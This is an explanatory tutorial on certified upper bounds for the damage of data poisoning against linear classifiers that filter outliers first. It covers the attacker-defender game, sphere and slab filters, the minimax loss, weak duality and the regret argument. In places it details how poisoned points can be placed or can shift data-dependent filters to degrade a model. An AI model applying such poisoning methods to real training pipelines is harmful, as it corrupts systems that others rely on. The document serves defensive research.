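# Certified bounds on the damage of data poisoning when the learner removes outliers first

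## Poisoning, outlier filters and what a certificate promises

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker plants examples in a model's training set so that the model makes more mistakes, or particular mistakes that suit the attacker. Many systems are exposed because they learn from data that outsiders supply. Spam filters learn from mail that users have marked, and developers build large datasets from anonymous sources on the web. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that traditional computer security isolates a system from outsiders, whereas dataset builders often invite them to contribute.

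A common defence against data poisoning deletes suspicious training points and then fits the model to the rest. The rule for deleting points is called a filter, and the literature also calls it data sanitization or outlier removal. Filters rely on the observation, repeated in the attack taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST (2025), that poisoned samples typically differ from ordinary ones. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, showed how to compute approximately how much harm an attacker can still do when the learner filters first. The result is a certificate, which is an upper bound on the loss that holds for every attack in a stated class, under stated assumptions.

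### The game

Steinhardt and colleagues model poisoning as a game between an attacker and a defender.

1. Chance supplies n clean points, independent draws from a distribution p*. Each point is a pair (x, y), where x is a list of numbers (the pixels of an image, say, or the words present in an e-mail) and y is a label, +1 or −1.
2. The attacker studies the clean points and adds εn poisoned points, with whatever positions and labels seem most harmful.
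3. The defender receives the mixture, with no mark to tell the two sorts of point apart, filters it, trains a model on what remains and incurs the test loss, which is the model's average loss on fresh points from p*.

The poisoning rate ε is the number of poisoned points per clean point, so ε = 0.03 means 3 poisoned points are added for every 100 clean ones. In robust statistics, the study of corrupted samples, researchers usually use α instead, the fraction of the whole training set that is poisoned. The two are related by α = ε/(1 + ε), so ε = 0.3 corresponds to α ≈ 0.23.

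The attacker in this game knows the defender's algorithm and all of the clean data. Steinhardt and colleagues justify this assumption by the principle that security should not depend on secrecy, and add that a determined attacker can often reconstruct the details anyway. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, also give the attacker the test set.

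The attacker can add points but cannot alter existing ones. This fits a service that continually collects reviews or feedback, where anyone can submit a new record but changing an old one would require breaking into the system. The attacker's only aim is to raise the average loss. NIST classifies this kind of indiscriminate attack as availability poisoning because it degrades the whole model. Targeted attacks, which aim at chosen inputs, and backdoor attacks, which aim at inputs carrying a hidden trigger, need a different analysis. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, call an attack effective when it raises the error by more than the poisoning rate. By that standard, an attacker who adds 3% poisoned points must raise the error by more than 3 percentage points.

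### The learner

The defender trains the model by empirical risk minimization. They pick a loss function ℓ(θ; x, y), which measures how badly a model with parameters θ fits the point (x, y), and choose the θ with the smallest total loss over the training points. Usually the defender also limits or penalizes the length of θ so that the model does not fit chance patterns in the sample.

The model is a linear classifier. It multiplies each entry of x by the corresponding weight in θ, adds up the products to get a score ⟨θ, x⟩, and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The boundary between the two predictions is a straight line when there are two features and a hyperplane when there are more. Adding a feature that always equals 1 allows the boundary not to pass through the origin.

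The defender cares about the 0-1 error, the fraction of points that the model gets wrong, but a support vector machine minimizes the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y⟨θ, x⟩). The product y⟨θ, x⟩ is positive when the prediction is right. The hinge loss is 0 when the product is 2, 0.5 when it is 0.5 (right, but too close to the boundary), and 4 when it is −3, where the 0-1 error is only 1. Since the hinge loss is never smaller than the 0-1 error, an upper bound on its average also bounds the error rate. If the average hinge loss on test data is at most 0.1, the model misclassifies at most 10% of that data. The hinge loss has no upper limit, so one badly misclassified point can outweigh hundreds of others.

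The hinge loss is also convex in θ. A function is convex if the straight segment between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph, as with a bowl. Sums of convex functions are convex, so the total training loss is convex whatever points the attacker adds, and training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. One can therefore treat the defender's final model as the minimizer of a known function, without following the steps of training. Steinhardt and colleagues warn that their upper bounds fail for non-convex losses, because an attacker might steer the optimization into a bad local minimum.

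### What one distant point can do

Suppose a model has one feature and one parameter, θ. The 1,000 clean training points are split evenly between x = +1 with label +1 and x = −1 with label −1. Training on them gives θ = 1, which classifies every point correctly. An attacker then adds one point at x = −2,000 with label +1, a poisoning rate of 0.001. Raising θ from 0 to 1 lowers the total loss on the clean points by 1,000 but raises the loss on the poisoned point by 2,000. The minimum moves to θ = −1/2,000, and the model misclassifies every clean point.

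Known theorems also support this, though each has its own conditions. Park, Weimer and Lee (2017), in *Resilient Linear Classification*, proved that for linear classifiers with a convex loss, altering one existing training point, rather than adding one, can be enough to make the model misclassify an entire class. The theorem concerns the worst dataset of a given size, so it does not show that every dataset is vulnerable. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, studied a teacher who tries to help the learner. They found that a single well-chosen example, with no other training data, determines the decision boundary of a support vector machine without an offset term. Steinhardt and colleagues cite both results and claim only that one poisoned point can "in some cases" change the model arbitrarily.

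Even without a filter, the average hinge loss on the clean points is bounded, but the bound is too weak to limit the error rate. The model θ = 0 has a hinge loss of exactly 1 on every point, so the minimizer's total loss is at most n + εn, and its average over the clean points is at most 1 + ε. This only shows that the error rate is at most 1 + ε, and an error rate can never exceed 1 anyway. In the example above, the clean hinge loss is 1.0005 and the error rate is 100%.

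In statistics, the breakdown point of an estimator is the fraction of the data that must be contaminated to push it to arbitrary values. For an ordinary average, a single observation is enough. In *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, Ke and Avella Medina (2026) consider this measure too pessimistic because it captures only total collapse, so they measure the largest shift that a given number of contaminated observations can cause. A poisoning certificate bounds a similar quantity, with test loss in place of the shift.

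A learner without a filter can still have some protection, because inputs often have natural limits. A pixel value, for example, may have to lie between 0 and 1. Such limits rule out some of the poisoned points that a filter would otherwise have to remove. Suya and colleagues ran leading attacks at ε = 0.03 against linear models with no filter. The error rose by less than 4 percentage points for some pairs of handwritten digits, but by more than 30 on a spam dataset.

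### The feasible set and two simple filters

The feasible set F contains every labelled point that the filter lets through. With D_c for the clean data and D_p for the poisoned data, the defender's model is

θ̂ = the θ that minimizes the sum of ℓ(θ; x, y) over all (x, y) in (D_c ∪ D_p) ∩ F.

An attacker gains nothing from a point outside F, so the filter in effect confines the attacker to F. Steinhardt and colleagues work with two filters, both of which use the class means. Write μ(y) for the mean of the points with label y, and μ(−y) for the mean of the other class. The sphere filter keeps points within a set distance r(y) of the mean of their class:

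F_sphere = {(x, y) : ‖x − μ(y)‖ ≤ r(y)}.

The slab filter looks only at position along the line between the two means, and keeps points that are close to their own mean in that direction:

F_slab = {(x, y) : |⟨x − μ(y), μ(y) − μ(−y)⟩| ≤ s(y)}.

Suppose, in two dimensions, that the +1 class has mean (2, 0) and the −1 class has mean (−2, 0), with r = 3 and s = 8 for both. For points labelled +1, the sphere filter keeps a disc of radius 3 around (2, 0), and the slab filter keeps a vertical strip from 0 to 4 on the horizontal axis, unbounded above and below. A +1 point at (−1, 0) passes the sphere filter even though it is much closer to the other class's mean, but the slab filter removes it. A +1 point at (2, 50) is inside the strip but far outside the disc, so only the sphere filter removes it. A defender who uses both filters keeps only the part of the disc inside the strip, so an attacker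 can move a +1 point toward the other class only as far as the strip's left edge, halfway between the two means. Both filters also depend on the label, so the point (2, 0) passes with the label +1 and fails with the label −1.

The learner has to choose the thresholds r and s. Steinhardt and colleagues mention thresholds that remove 30% of the data, and Koh and colleagues give the example of discarding the most extreme 5% of each class. Such filters also delete clean points, and the certificate has to account for their removal.

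### Fixed, oracle and data-dependent filters

The source of the class means in these formulas matters more to the theory than the shape of the filter. A fixed filter is one that the poisoned data cannot change. Examples are a rule that admits only documents made up of words from an approved list, and an oracle filter, which uses the true clean distribution, including the true class means. No real defender has that knowledge. Steinhardt and colleagues study the oracle because it favors the defender, so if an attack succeeds against it, a realistic version of the same filter is unlikely to do better.

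In practice, a defender computes the class means from the whole training set, poison included, which makes the filter data-dependent. In the procedure Koh and colleagues describe, the defender fits the filter's parameters to the mix of clean and poisoned data, sets the threshold so that a chosen share of each class falls outside it, discards those points, and trains on the rest. The poisoned points can therefore shift the filter as well as the model.

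### Testing against attacks and bounding all of them

A developer can test a filter by running known poisoning methods on a clean dataset and recording the damage, but this shows only that at least that much harm is possible. An untried attack could do more, and Steinhardt and colleagues stress that the space of possible attacks is close to limitless. Koh and colleagues found that none of the existing attacks they tried got past the five kinds of filter in their study, but they then designed three new attacks that did. Something similar happened in research on evasion attacks, which manipulate a model's inputs after training. According to NIST, one group circumvented 13 published defences by adapting its attacks to each.

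A certificate bounds the damage from every possible attack, and the one-feature example is small enough to prove one by hand. Suppose the defender uses a fixed sphere filter with radius 5 around the class means +1 and −1. Every poisoned point that survives then has a product yx of at least −4. For any θ below 1, raising θ lowers the clean loss by 1,000 per unit, while each poisoned point can raise the total loss by at most 4 per unit. With fewer than 250 poisoned points, the total loss therefore keeps falling until θ reaches 1, and a model with θ of 1 or more classifies every clean point correctly. This holds for any ε below 0.25, wherever the attacker puts the points. The proof requires the filter to be fixed. If the defender computed the means from the clean and poisoned data together, 200 points at −6 with the label +1 would drag the mean of that class to −1, pass the filter and flip the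 sign of θ.

The calculation used the clean points, and so does the 2017 certificate. At deployment, a defender does not have the clean data separately, since otherwise it could simply train on that. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore present their bound as a way to assess a defence at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed model. A team that wants to protect an image classifier can compute certificates on several image datasets known to be clean, and gain some confidence in the filter before using it on data of unknown origin. No theorem guarantees that the results will carry over to the new data, so the team has to judge whether they will.

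The bound is also approximate. According to Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, the 2017 bound can be read as a bound on test loss only if the training and test data closely resemble each other, and it treats the filter as if it kept every clean point. Costa and colleagues try to solve the exact problem for logistic regression with no filter and features between 0 and 1, maximizing the clean training loss over the attacker's points. Their experiments on eight datasets illustrate how hard it is, even in this restricted setting, to certify that an attack is the worst possible. Steinhardt and colleagues avoid the exact problem by bounding the minimax loss instead, which is the largest training loss on clean and poisoned data together that an attacker can force on a learner that minimizes that loss.

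## Replacing worst-case test loss with a quantity that can be computed

A defender wants to know the largest test loss that any attacker can force. This is max T(θ̂), where T(θ) is the test loss of a model θ and the maximum is over all sets D_p of εn poisoned points. L(θ; S) denotes the total loss of θ over a finite set of points S.

Nobody can compute the worst-case test loss directly, partly because p* is unknown but mainly because the attacker and defender optimize different functions. The attacker picks D_p to raise the test loss, and the defender responds with the θ that has the smallest training loss. This nested problem is called bilevel optimization, and it is intractable in general. To score a single candidate D_p, the attacker has to run the defender's whole training procedure, and the number of candidates is enormous. One dataset in the 2017 experiments has 13,007 training images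 of 784 pixels each, so at a poisoning rate of 0.03 the attacker chooses 390 images, or about 300,000 pixel values.

Steinhardt and colleagues get around this by giving the attacker the defender's own objective. If the attacker tries to raise the same training loss that the defender tries to lower, the problem becomes a contest over one function, which is much easier to solve. Their derivation goes from one objective to the other as follows:

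max T(θ̂)

(i) ≈ max (1/n) L(θ̂; D_c)

(ii) ≤ max (1/n) L(θ̂; D_c ∪ (D_p ∩ F))

(iii) ≈ max (1/n) L(θ̃; D_c ∪ (D_p ∩ F))

= max over D_p ⊆ F of min over θ of (1/n) L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p) = M.

The set D_c ∪ (D_p ∩ F) contains all the clean points and the poisoned points that pass the filter. Training on this set would give the model θ̃. The real defender's filter also removes some clean points, so the defender gets θ̂ instead. Step (ii) is a true inequality, but steps (i) and (iii) are approximations, which Steinhardt and colleagues present as the certificate's two assumptions.

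The last line holds with equality. By definition θ̃ minimizes the total loss on its training set, so its loss there equals the minimum over θ. The attacker can also keep every poisoned point inside F without weakening the attack, because the filter deletes any point outside F and adding a point inside F can never lower the minimum of a non-negative loss. The result is M, the minimax loss.

### From test loss to clean training loss

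The clean training points are a random sample from p*, so if a model is chosen before the sample is drawn, its average loss on them should differ from its test loss only by a small sampling error. But the defender fits θ̂ to D_c, and the attacker looks at D_c before choosing D_p. The attacker might therefore steer the defender to a model that does well on the clean training points but badly on new ones, which Steinhardt and colleagues call an overfitting attack. M could then stay low while the test loss was high.

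To rule this out, they need a bound on the gap between training and test loss that holds for all permitted models at once, so that it no longer matters which one the attacker steers toward. Statisticians call this uniform convergence. Steinhardt and colleagues take their bound from Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari, in *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*. With probability at least 1 − δ, every θ of length at most ρ satisfies

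T(θ) ≤ (1/n) L(θ; D_c) + ρR(√(4/n) + √(log(1/δ)/2n)).

Here n is the number of clean points, and ρ is the defender's limit on the length of θ. R is a length that no input x drawn from p* exceeds, so the attacker's points do not affect it. If the features record which words occur in an e-mail, a message with 400 distinct words has length 20, so R is at least 20 for a distribution containing such messages. δ is the probability that the clean sample is so unrepresentative that the bound fails, and log is the natural logarithm.

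The product ρR appears because no score ⟨θ, x⟩ can be larger than the length of θ times the length of x. The term with √(4/n) comes from a measure of the models' flexibility, which is how well the best permitted model can match random signs, +1 or −1, assigned to the inputs. The better it matches them, the more it could overfit real data. For linear models this measure is at most ρR/√n, and the bound contains it twice. The other term makes the bound hold with high probability, and it grows as δ shrinks. The theorem also requires that the loss depend on a point only through y⟨θ, x⟩ and change no faster than that product does. The hinge loss satisfies both conditions.

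MNIST-1-7 contains 13,007 images of handwritten 1s and 7s. With n = 13,007 and δ = 0.05, √(4/n) is 0.0175 and √(log(20)/26,014) is 0.0107, so the theorem bounds the gap between training and test loss by about 0.028·ρR. Steinhardt and colleagues certify a loss below 0.1 on this dataset with an oracle filter at ε = 0.3. Once ρR exceeds about 3.5, the bound on the gap is above 0.1 and therefore larger than the certified loss. At ρR = 10 it is 0.28. They also certify a loss below 0.1 on Dogfish, a set of 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. There the bound on the gap is 0.076·ρR, which exceeds 0.1 once ρR is about 1.3.

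Raising the confidence by lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 increases the gap on MNIST-1-7 only from 0.028·ρR to 0.034·ρR. The gap shrinks as 1/√n, so bringing it down to 0.01·ρR would take about 104,000 clean images. For the hinge loss, the formula also gives a gap that is slightly too small. The general theorem behind it includes the largest value the loss can take, which is 1 + ρR for the hinge loss, but the formula uses ρR. Correcting this adds another 0.011 on MNIST-1-7.

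### Choosing the length limit

The defender can make the gap arbitrarily small by choosing a small ρ, but a small ρ forces a high hinge loss. A point has zero hinge loss only if its score is at least 1 on the correct side, and no score exceeds ρR, so every model has a hinge loss of at least 1 − ρR on every point. If ρR is 0.5, the average loss is at least 0.5 even if there is no attacker and the model classifies everything correctly. For M to be below 0.1, ρR has to be above 0.9. So on MNIST-1-7, only values of ρR between 0.9 and 3.5 can give both a certified loss and a theoretical gap below 0.1.

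The lower end of that range can't be reached in practice, because every input would have to be as long as possible and point straight along θ. The realistic value depends on how far the classes are from the boundary relative to the size of the inputs. Suppose the nearest points of each class lie at distance 1 from the best boundary and the longest inputs have length 10. Giving every point zero loss then requires ρ = 1, so ρR is 10.

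M never increases as ρ grows, because the defender then minimizes over more models, but the theoretical gap grows in proportion to ρ. A designer with clean data can compute M for several values of ρ, add the gap to each, and look for the ρ with the smallest total.

Practitioners rarely set ρ directly and usually add a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the average training loss instead. Kakade and colleagues treat the penalty and the hard limit as closely related, and a penalty does imply a limit. The model θ = 0 has an average hinge loss of 1 and no penalty, whatever points the attacker adds. The trained model does at least as well on the penalized objective, so its penalty is at most 1 and its length is at most √(2/λ).

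Koh and colleagues chose λ = 0.01 for MNIST-1-7 by validation, which limits the length of θ to at most 14. Each of the 784 pixels lies between 0 and 1, so no image is longer than 28. ρR could therefore be almost 400 and the gap about 11, which is useless when the model θ = 0 has a loss of only 1. Real images and trained models are shorter than these limits, but the product of their lengths would have to be more than a hundred times smaller for the gap to fall to 0.1. The theorem shows that a defender can make step (i) safe by regularizing hard enough, but not that it is safe at the settings people normally use.

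### Do real attacks exploit overfitting?

Koh and colleagues ran a relevant experiment on the Enron spam dataset, which has 4,137 training e-mails and more than 5,000 word features. With more features than examples, a linear model can easily overfit. They built their attacks for a defender with λ = 0.09 and added 3% poisoned points. They then varied the defender's λ from 0.009 to 0.9 without changing the attacks. This lowers the limit √(2/λ) on the model's length from about 15 to about 1.5.

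Against a defender with the sphere filter, the test error generally rose with the regularization strength λ, whereas it should have fallen if the attacks worked by overfitting. The sphere filter looks only at where the points lie, so it made the same deletions at every λ, and the whole change came from the model. Without poisoning, the error was about 3%. The influence attack moves poisoned points step by step in the direction that increases the test loss. At the weakest regularization, λ = 0.009, it raised the error to less than 10%, while the min-max attack, an improved version of the 2017 attack, still raised it to 22%.

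Koh and colleagues concluded that their attacks were not exploiting overfitting. They argue that a strongly regularized model cannot fit both the poisoned and the clean points, so it fits the clean ones less well. They suggest that defenders may want to use less regularization. Results were more mixed for a filter that deletes points with high loss. The points it deletes depend on the trained model, and stronger regularization sometimes helped it catch poisoned points it had missed before.

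This is reassuring about step (i), at least for these attacks on this dataset. The influence attack is the most informative case, because it targets test loss directly and its design allows it to exploit overfitting. However, Koh and colleagues optimized it for λ = 0.09 and did not re-optimize it for the weaker settings. An attacker who knew the defender would use λ = 0.009 might find a different attack that does overfit. The theorem covers such an attacker only when ρR is small, and reducing λ, as the experiment suggests doing, makes ρR larger.

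Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) take a more favorable view of regularization in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*. In tests of logistic regression and deep networks on image datasets, they found that fixing the regularization strength λ too low leaves the model vulnerable to attack, and fixing it too high reduces accuracy when there is no attack. When the defender instead learned λ from a small set of trusted data, the learned value rose with the number of poisoned points and reduced their effect. They argue that studies with a constant λ underestimate robustness. They say their results are not directly comparable with those of Koh and colleagues because the threat model is different. Their attacker accounts for how the defender will choose λ, and their defender has trusted data to choose it with.

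The disagreement matters for certificates because M assumes a single ρ fixed before the attack. A defender without trusted data has to tune ρ on the poisoned set, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge, so the attacker can influence ρ as well as θ. One way to allow for this is to fix a list of candidate values in advance and take the worst result. M is largest at the smallest ρ on the list, and the theoretical gap is largest at the largest ρ.

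### Adding the loss on the poisoned points

Step (ii) adds the loss on the surviving poisoned points to the loss on the clean points. The hinge loss is never negative, so this cannot lower the total, and the inequality holds for every model, attack, sample size and data distribution. It could fail for a loss that can be negative, such as −y⟨θ, x⟩. A poisoned point that the model fits well would then contribute a negative amount, which could offset the loss from errors on the clean points.

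The formula divides by n, the number of clean points, even though the sum now includes poisoned ones. Dividing by the total number of points could give a value below the average clean loss, which would not be an upper bound on it. For example, if 1,000 clean points have a total loss of 100 and 30 poisoned points have no loss, the clean average is 0.1, but dividing by 1,030 gives 0.097. Koh and colleagues average over the combined set and correct for this by multiplying by 1 + ε.

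This step loosens the bound because M also counts the loss on the attacker's own poisoned points, which harms no one. The effect is small if the trained model fits those points well, but M may be far above the real damage if the fit is bad.

### Pretending that the filter deletes no clean points

So far the chain has used θ̂, the model that the defender trains on the filtered data. Step (iii) replaces it with θ̃, which is also trained on the clean points that the filter deleted. Steinhardt and colleagues expect the difference to be small as long as the filter does not remove important clean points.

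The replacement never increases the number, because θ̃ by definition has the lowest possible total loss on the full clean data plus the surviving poison, and θ̂'s loss is at least as high. Any error in step (iii) therefore makes the certificate too optimistic.

The one-feature example from the previous section shows how this can go wrong. The 1,000 clean points lie at +1 and −1 with matching labels. Suppose a fixed filter allows points at −15 with the label +1 but deletes 300 of the clean points because of a field the model does not use. The attacker adds 50 points at −15. With all the clean points present, raising θ toward 1 lowers the total clean loss by 1,000 per unit and raises the total poisoned loss by 750, so training ends at θ = 1 and the model classifies every clean point correctly. Each poisoned point has a loss of 16 at θ = 1, which gives M = 0.8. But the real defender has only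 700 clean points left, so raising θ lowers their total loss by only 700 per unit, less than the 750 it adds to the poisoned loss. Training ends at θ = −1/15, the model misclassifies every clean point, and the average clean loss is 1.07, which is above M.

When the filter is fixed, the error in step (iii) is bounded. The total loss of θ̂ on the clean points that the filter keeps is at most nM, because the defender chose θ̂ to minimize the loss on a set that includes those points, and θ̃ achieves at most nM on a larger set. This bound doesn't cover the deleted clean points, so the average clean loss is at most M plus 1/n times the total loss of θ̂ on those points. In the example this gives 0.8 + 0.3 × 1.07, or 1.12, which is above 1.07.

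This correction can be large. The hinge loss on a single point can be as high as 1 + ρR, which is 4 when ρR = 3. In that case, a filter that deletes 5% of the clean points could add as much as 0.2 to the bound, and one that deletes 30% could add as much as 1.2. If the sphere filter and the slab filter each delete 30% of the clean points, together they delete between 30% and 60%.

How much this matters depends on which points the filter deletes. If they resemble the points that remain, the model will usually fit them anyway. The filter does more harm when it deletes a small group of clean points that differ from the rest of their class. Suppose that 5% of the messages in a spam dataset are spam in a second language. Their words put them far from the mean of the spam class, so a tight sphere filter deletes them, and the trained model never learns those words. It scores such messages near 0,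 so their hinge loss is near 1, which adds about 0.05 to the average loss. M does not include this increase, because θ̃ was trained on those messages.

An attacker cannot influence which clean points a fixed filter removes, but can try to make a data-dependent filter remove the ones that would have done most to keep the model accurate, for instance by dragging the class mean away from them. Koh and colleagues note that their analysis favors the defender by ignoring this possibility. When they design their attacks, they assume, as in step (iii), that the filter removes no clean points. The error rates they report do not depend on this assumption, because the defender in their experiments does filter the data before training.

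### From hinge loss to error rate

The bound on hinge loss also bounds the error rate, because the hinge loss is never smaller than the 0-1 error. The bound on the error rate is usually loose, since the hinge loss is also positive for correct predictions near the boundary. For models trained on clean data, Steinhardt and colleagues measured a test hinge loss of 0.03 on MNIST-1-7 and 0.05 on Dogfish, with an error rate of 0.01 on both. A small ρ makes the bound even looser, because every score is then close to 0 and even a perfect classifier has a high hinge loss.

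A designer with clean data can check most of the assumptions, but testing particular attacks does not rule out a different attack that violates them.

| Step | Assumption | How to check it on data | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (i) Test loss ≈ clean training loss | Large clean sample from p*; small ρR | Compute 0.028·ρR or its equivalent for n; compare training and test loss under known attacks | Few clean points, long inputs, weak regularization, test data from another distribution |
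| (ii) Add the loss on poisoned points | The loss is never negative | Follows from the formula for the loss | A loss that can go below zero |
| (iii) Ignore deleted clean points | The filter removes no clean point that matters | Train with and without the deleted clean points; measure the loss of θ̂ on them | Aggressive thresholds, unusual subgroups, an attacker who gets good points deleted |
| Final equality with M | Training reaches the global minimum | Compare the training loss with that of an exact convex solver | Non-convex losses |
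| Hinge loss to error rate | Each mistake costs at least 1 | Follows from the formula for the loss | A loss that can be below 1 on a misclassified point |

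## Computing the bound when the filter is fixed

The minimax loss M gives the attacker and the defender a single objective, but it is still a maximum over every poisoned set the attacker could build. Steinhardt and colleagues avoid searching over these sets by computing an upper bound on M. In the same run, they build an attack that gives a lower bound on M. Their method requires a fixed filter.

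### Reversing the order of play

In the definition of M, the attacker chooses D_p first and the defender then picks the θ that fits the mixture best. Suppose instead that the defender has to commit to a θ first, and the attacker chooses D_p knowing it. The defender can only do worse, because they no longer see the attack before choosing. In symbols,

M = max over D_p ⊆ F of min over θ of (1/n) L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p)
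≤ min over θ of max over D_p ⊆ F of (1/n) L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p).

This inequality is weak duality. Both minimums are over the models the defender is allowed to choose, which here are all θ of length at most ρ.

The reversed problem is much easier for the attacker. The loss on the poisoned points is a sum of εn terms, one per point, and with θ fixed the position of one point has no effect on the terms of the others. Each point therefore does most harm at the place in F where the loss of θ is highest, and that place is the same for all of them. The best attack on a fixed θ is εn copies of one point, which adds ε times the loss at that point to the average. This gives the bound function

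U(θ) = (1/n) L(θ; D_c) + ε · max over (x, y) in F of ℓ(θ; x, y),

and M ≤ U(θ) for every permitted θ. No optimization is needed to trust this. Whatever the attacker adds, the defender's trained model has a total training loss no higher than that of θ, and the training loss of θ, divided by n, is at most U(θ). Anyone can propose a θ, by any method, and compute a valid upper bound on M from it. A poor choice gives a high bound but never a false one. The model θ = 0, for instance, gives U(0) = 1 + ε, the bound that holds even without a filter.

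The argument for a single point applies only to a fixed θ. When the defender trains after seeing the attack, the attacker may need more than one distinct point. Koh and colleagues proved that two, one for each label, are enough for a support vector machine or logistic regression if the feasible points of each class form a convex set. Their theorem allows fractional copies of the two points, so, as Costa and colleagues point out, it does not cover an attacker who must add a whole number of points of each class.

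### An example with one parameter

In the one-feature data from the first section, half of the clean points are at x = 1 (label +1) and half are at x = −1 (label −1). The filter is now a fixed sphere of radius 3 around each of these two means, so it keeps points labelled +1 from −2 to 4 and points labelled −1 from −4 to 2. The model is a single number θ between −ρ and ρ, with ρ at least 1. The hinge loss depends on a point only through the product yx, which equals 1 for every clean point and which the attacker can set to any value from −2 to 4.

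For θ between 0 and 1, the average clean loss is 1 − θ. The worst feasible product is −2, with loss 1 + 2θ, so

U(θ) = 1 − θ + ε(1 + 2θ) = 1 + ε − (1 − 2ε)θ.

When θ is above 1, the clean loss is 0 and U(θ) = ε(1 + 2θ), which rises with θ. When θ is below 0, the worst product is 4 and U(θ) = 1 − θ + ε(1 − 4θ), which rises as θ becomes more negative. The minimum is therefore 3ε, at θ = 1, if ε is below 0.5, and 1 + ε, at θ = 0, if ε is above 0.5. A poisoning rate of 0.1 gives a bound of 0.3, and a rate of 0.6 gives 1.6.

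The bound depends on the choice of θ. At ε = 0.6, the model that fits the clean data, θ = 1, gives U(1) = 1.8, which is worse than the 1.6 from θ = 0. Suya and colleagues use the clean model in a similar bound, which adds its loss to ε times the loss of a point misclassified by the full width of the feasible set, measured along the model's weights. Here that width is 8 at θ = 1, so at ε = 0.1 the formula gives 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, three times U(1). The formula has the advantage of separating the effect of the data from the effect of the feasible set. They note that the clean model may not give the tightest bound and leave the search for a better one to future work.

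### The algorithm

Steinhardt and colleagues search for a good θ with an algorithm that also produces an attack. The algorithm starts with θ₀ = 0 and keeps a running total z of past steps, also starting at 0. It runs for εn steps, with a step size η that the designer chooses. At step t it does the following.

1. Find the feasible point (x_t, y_t) on which the current model θ_{t−1} has the highest loss.
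2. Compute U(θ_{t−1}) from that point and store it as U* if it is the lowest value so far.
3. Compute g_t, the gradient of (1/n) L(θ; D_c) + ε ℓ(θ; x_t, y_t) at θ_{t−1}. The gradient is the direction in which this quantity rises fastest.
4. Subtract g_t from z and set θ_t = z/c. The divisor c is 1/η or, if larger, the largest value that ‖z‖/ρ has reached so far, so θ_t is never longer than ρ.
5. Add (x_t, y_t) to the candidate attack.

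When the algorithm finishes, U* is the certificate and the εn stored points are the candidate attack. On MNIST-1-7 at ε = 0.03, it optimizes 390 images one at a time rather than jointly.

In the one-parameter example, take ε = 0.1, ρ = 2 and η = 0.5. At θ = 0 every feasible point has the same loss, so we suppose the algorithm picks one with product −2. The clean points contribute −1 to the gradient and the poisoned point contributes 0.2, so θ moves up by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The first six models are 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, and the values of U are 1.1, 0.78, 0.46, 0.34, 0.32 and 0.3. The next step may take θ to 0.9, where U is 0.38, but U* stays at 0.3. The worst product is −2 at every step, so the candidate attack puts all its points at that product. Training on the clean data and this attack gives θ = 1 and a training loss of 0.3, equal to U*.

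Koh and colleagues use a version for a defender who penalizes the length of θ instead of limiting it. This version adds (1 + ε)(λ/2)‖θ‖² to U, where λ is the penalty strength, follows the gradient of the sum, and skips the rescaling in step 4.

### Why the attack and the bound meet

Any set of εn feasible points gives a lower bound on M, because M is the maximum over all such sets. The difference between U* and the training loss that the candidate attack forces is the duality gap. M lies somewhere in that interval, so a small gap means that U* is close to M. Proposition 1 of Steinhardt and colleagues limits the gap. Let D_p be the candidate attack and θ̃ the model that minimizes the loss on D_c ∪ D_p. Then

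(1/n) L(θ̃; D_c ∪ D_p) ≤ M ≤ U*,

U* − (1/n) L(θ̃; D_c ∪ D_p) ≤ Regret(εn)/(εn).

Regret is a concept from online learning, where a learner picks a model in each round and only then sees the loss function for that round. After T rounds, regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the single model that would have been best for all T rounds together. In the algorithm above, the loss function for round t is

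f_t(θ) = (1/n) L(θ; D_c) + ε ℓ(θ; x_t, y_t),

and the learner faces it with θ_{t−1}. So

Regret(T) = [f₁(θ₀) + … + f_T(θ_{T−1})] − min over θ of [f₁(θ) + … + f_T(θ)].

The proof takes a few lines. The point (x_t, y_t) is the worst one for θ_{t−1}, so f_t(θ_{t−1}) is exactly U(θ_{t−1}), and the first bracket is a sum of values of U. Now divide everything by T = εn. Each poisoned point in the second bracket gets the weight ε/(εn) = 1/n, the same weight as a clean point, so the minimum becomes (1/n) L(θ̃; D_c ∪ D_p). This gives

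average of the U values − (1/n) L(θ̃; D_c ∪ D_p) = Regret(εn)/(εn).

U* is the smallest of the U values, so it is at most their average, which gives the inequality for the gap. The inequalities on either side of M hold because, as shown above, a particular attack cannot beat the best attack and no value of U lies below M.

It remains to show that the regret is small. Steinhardt and colleagues state, without giving the proof, that their algorithm satisfies

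Regret(T) ≤ ρ²/(2η) + the sum over t of ‖g_t‖²/(2c_t),

where c_t is the divisor at step t. The divisor is never below 1/η. If no gradient is longer than G, the right side is therefore at most ρ²/(2η) + ηTG²/2. The choice η = ρ/(G√T) makes the two terms equal and the total ρG√T, so the average regret is at most ρG/√T. It falls to zero as the dataset grows. The average falls faster, in proportion to log(T)/T, when c_t increases steadily. This happens if the gradients keep pushing θ against the length limit.

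These rates give only weak guarantees for a given dataset. With the hinge loss, G is at most (1 + ε)R, where R now has to cover the feasible points as well as the clean ones. On MNIST-1-7, the average regret is at most about 0.021·ρR at ε = 0.3, where the algorithm takes 3,902 steps, and 0.052·ρR at ε = 0.03. At ρR = 10 the second figure is 0.52, several times larger than a useful certificate. But a designer can compute both ends of the interval and measure the actual gap, and U* is valid whatever the regret.

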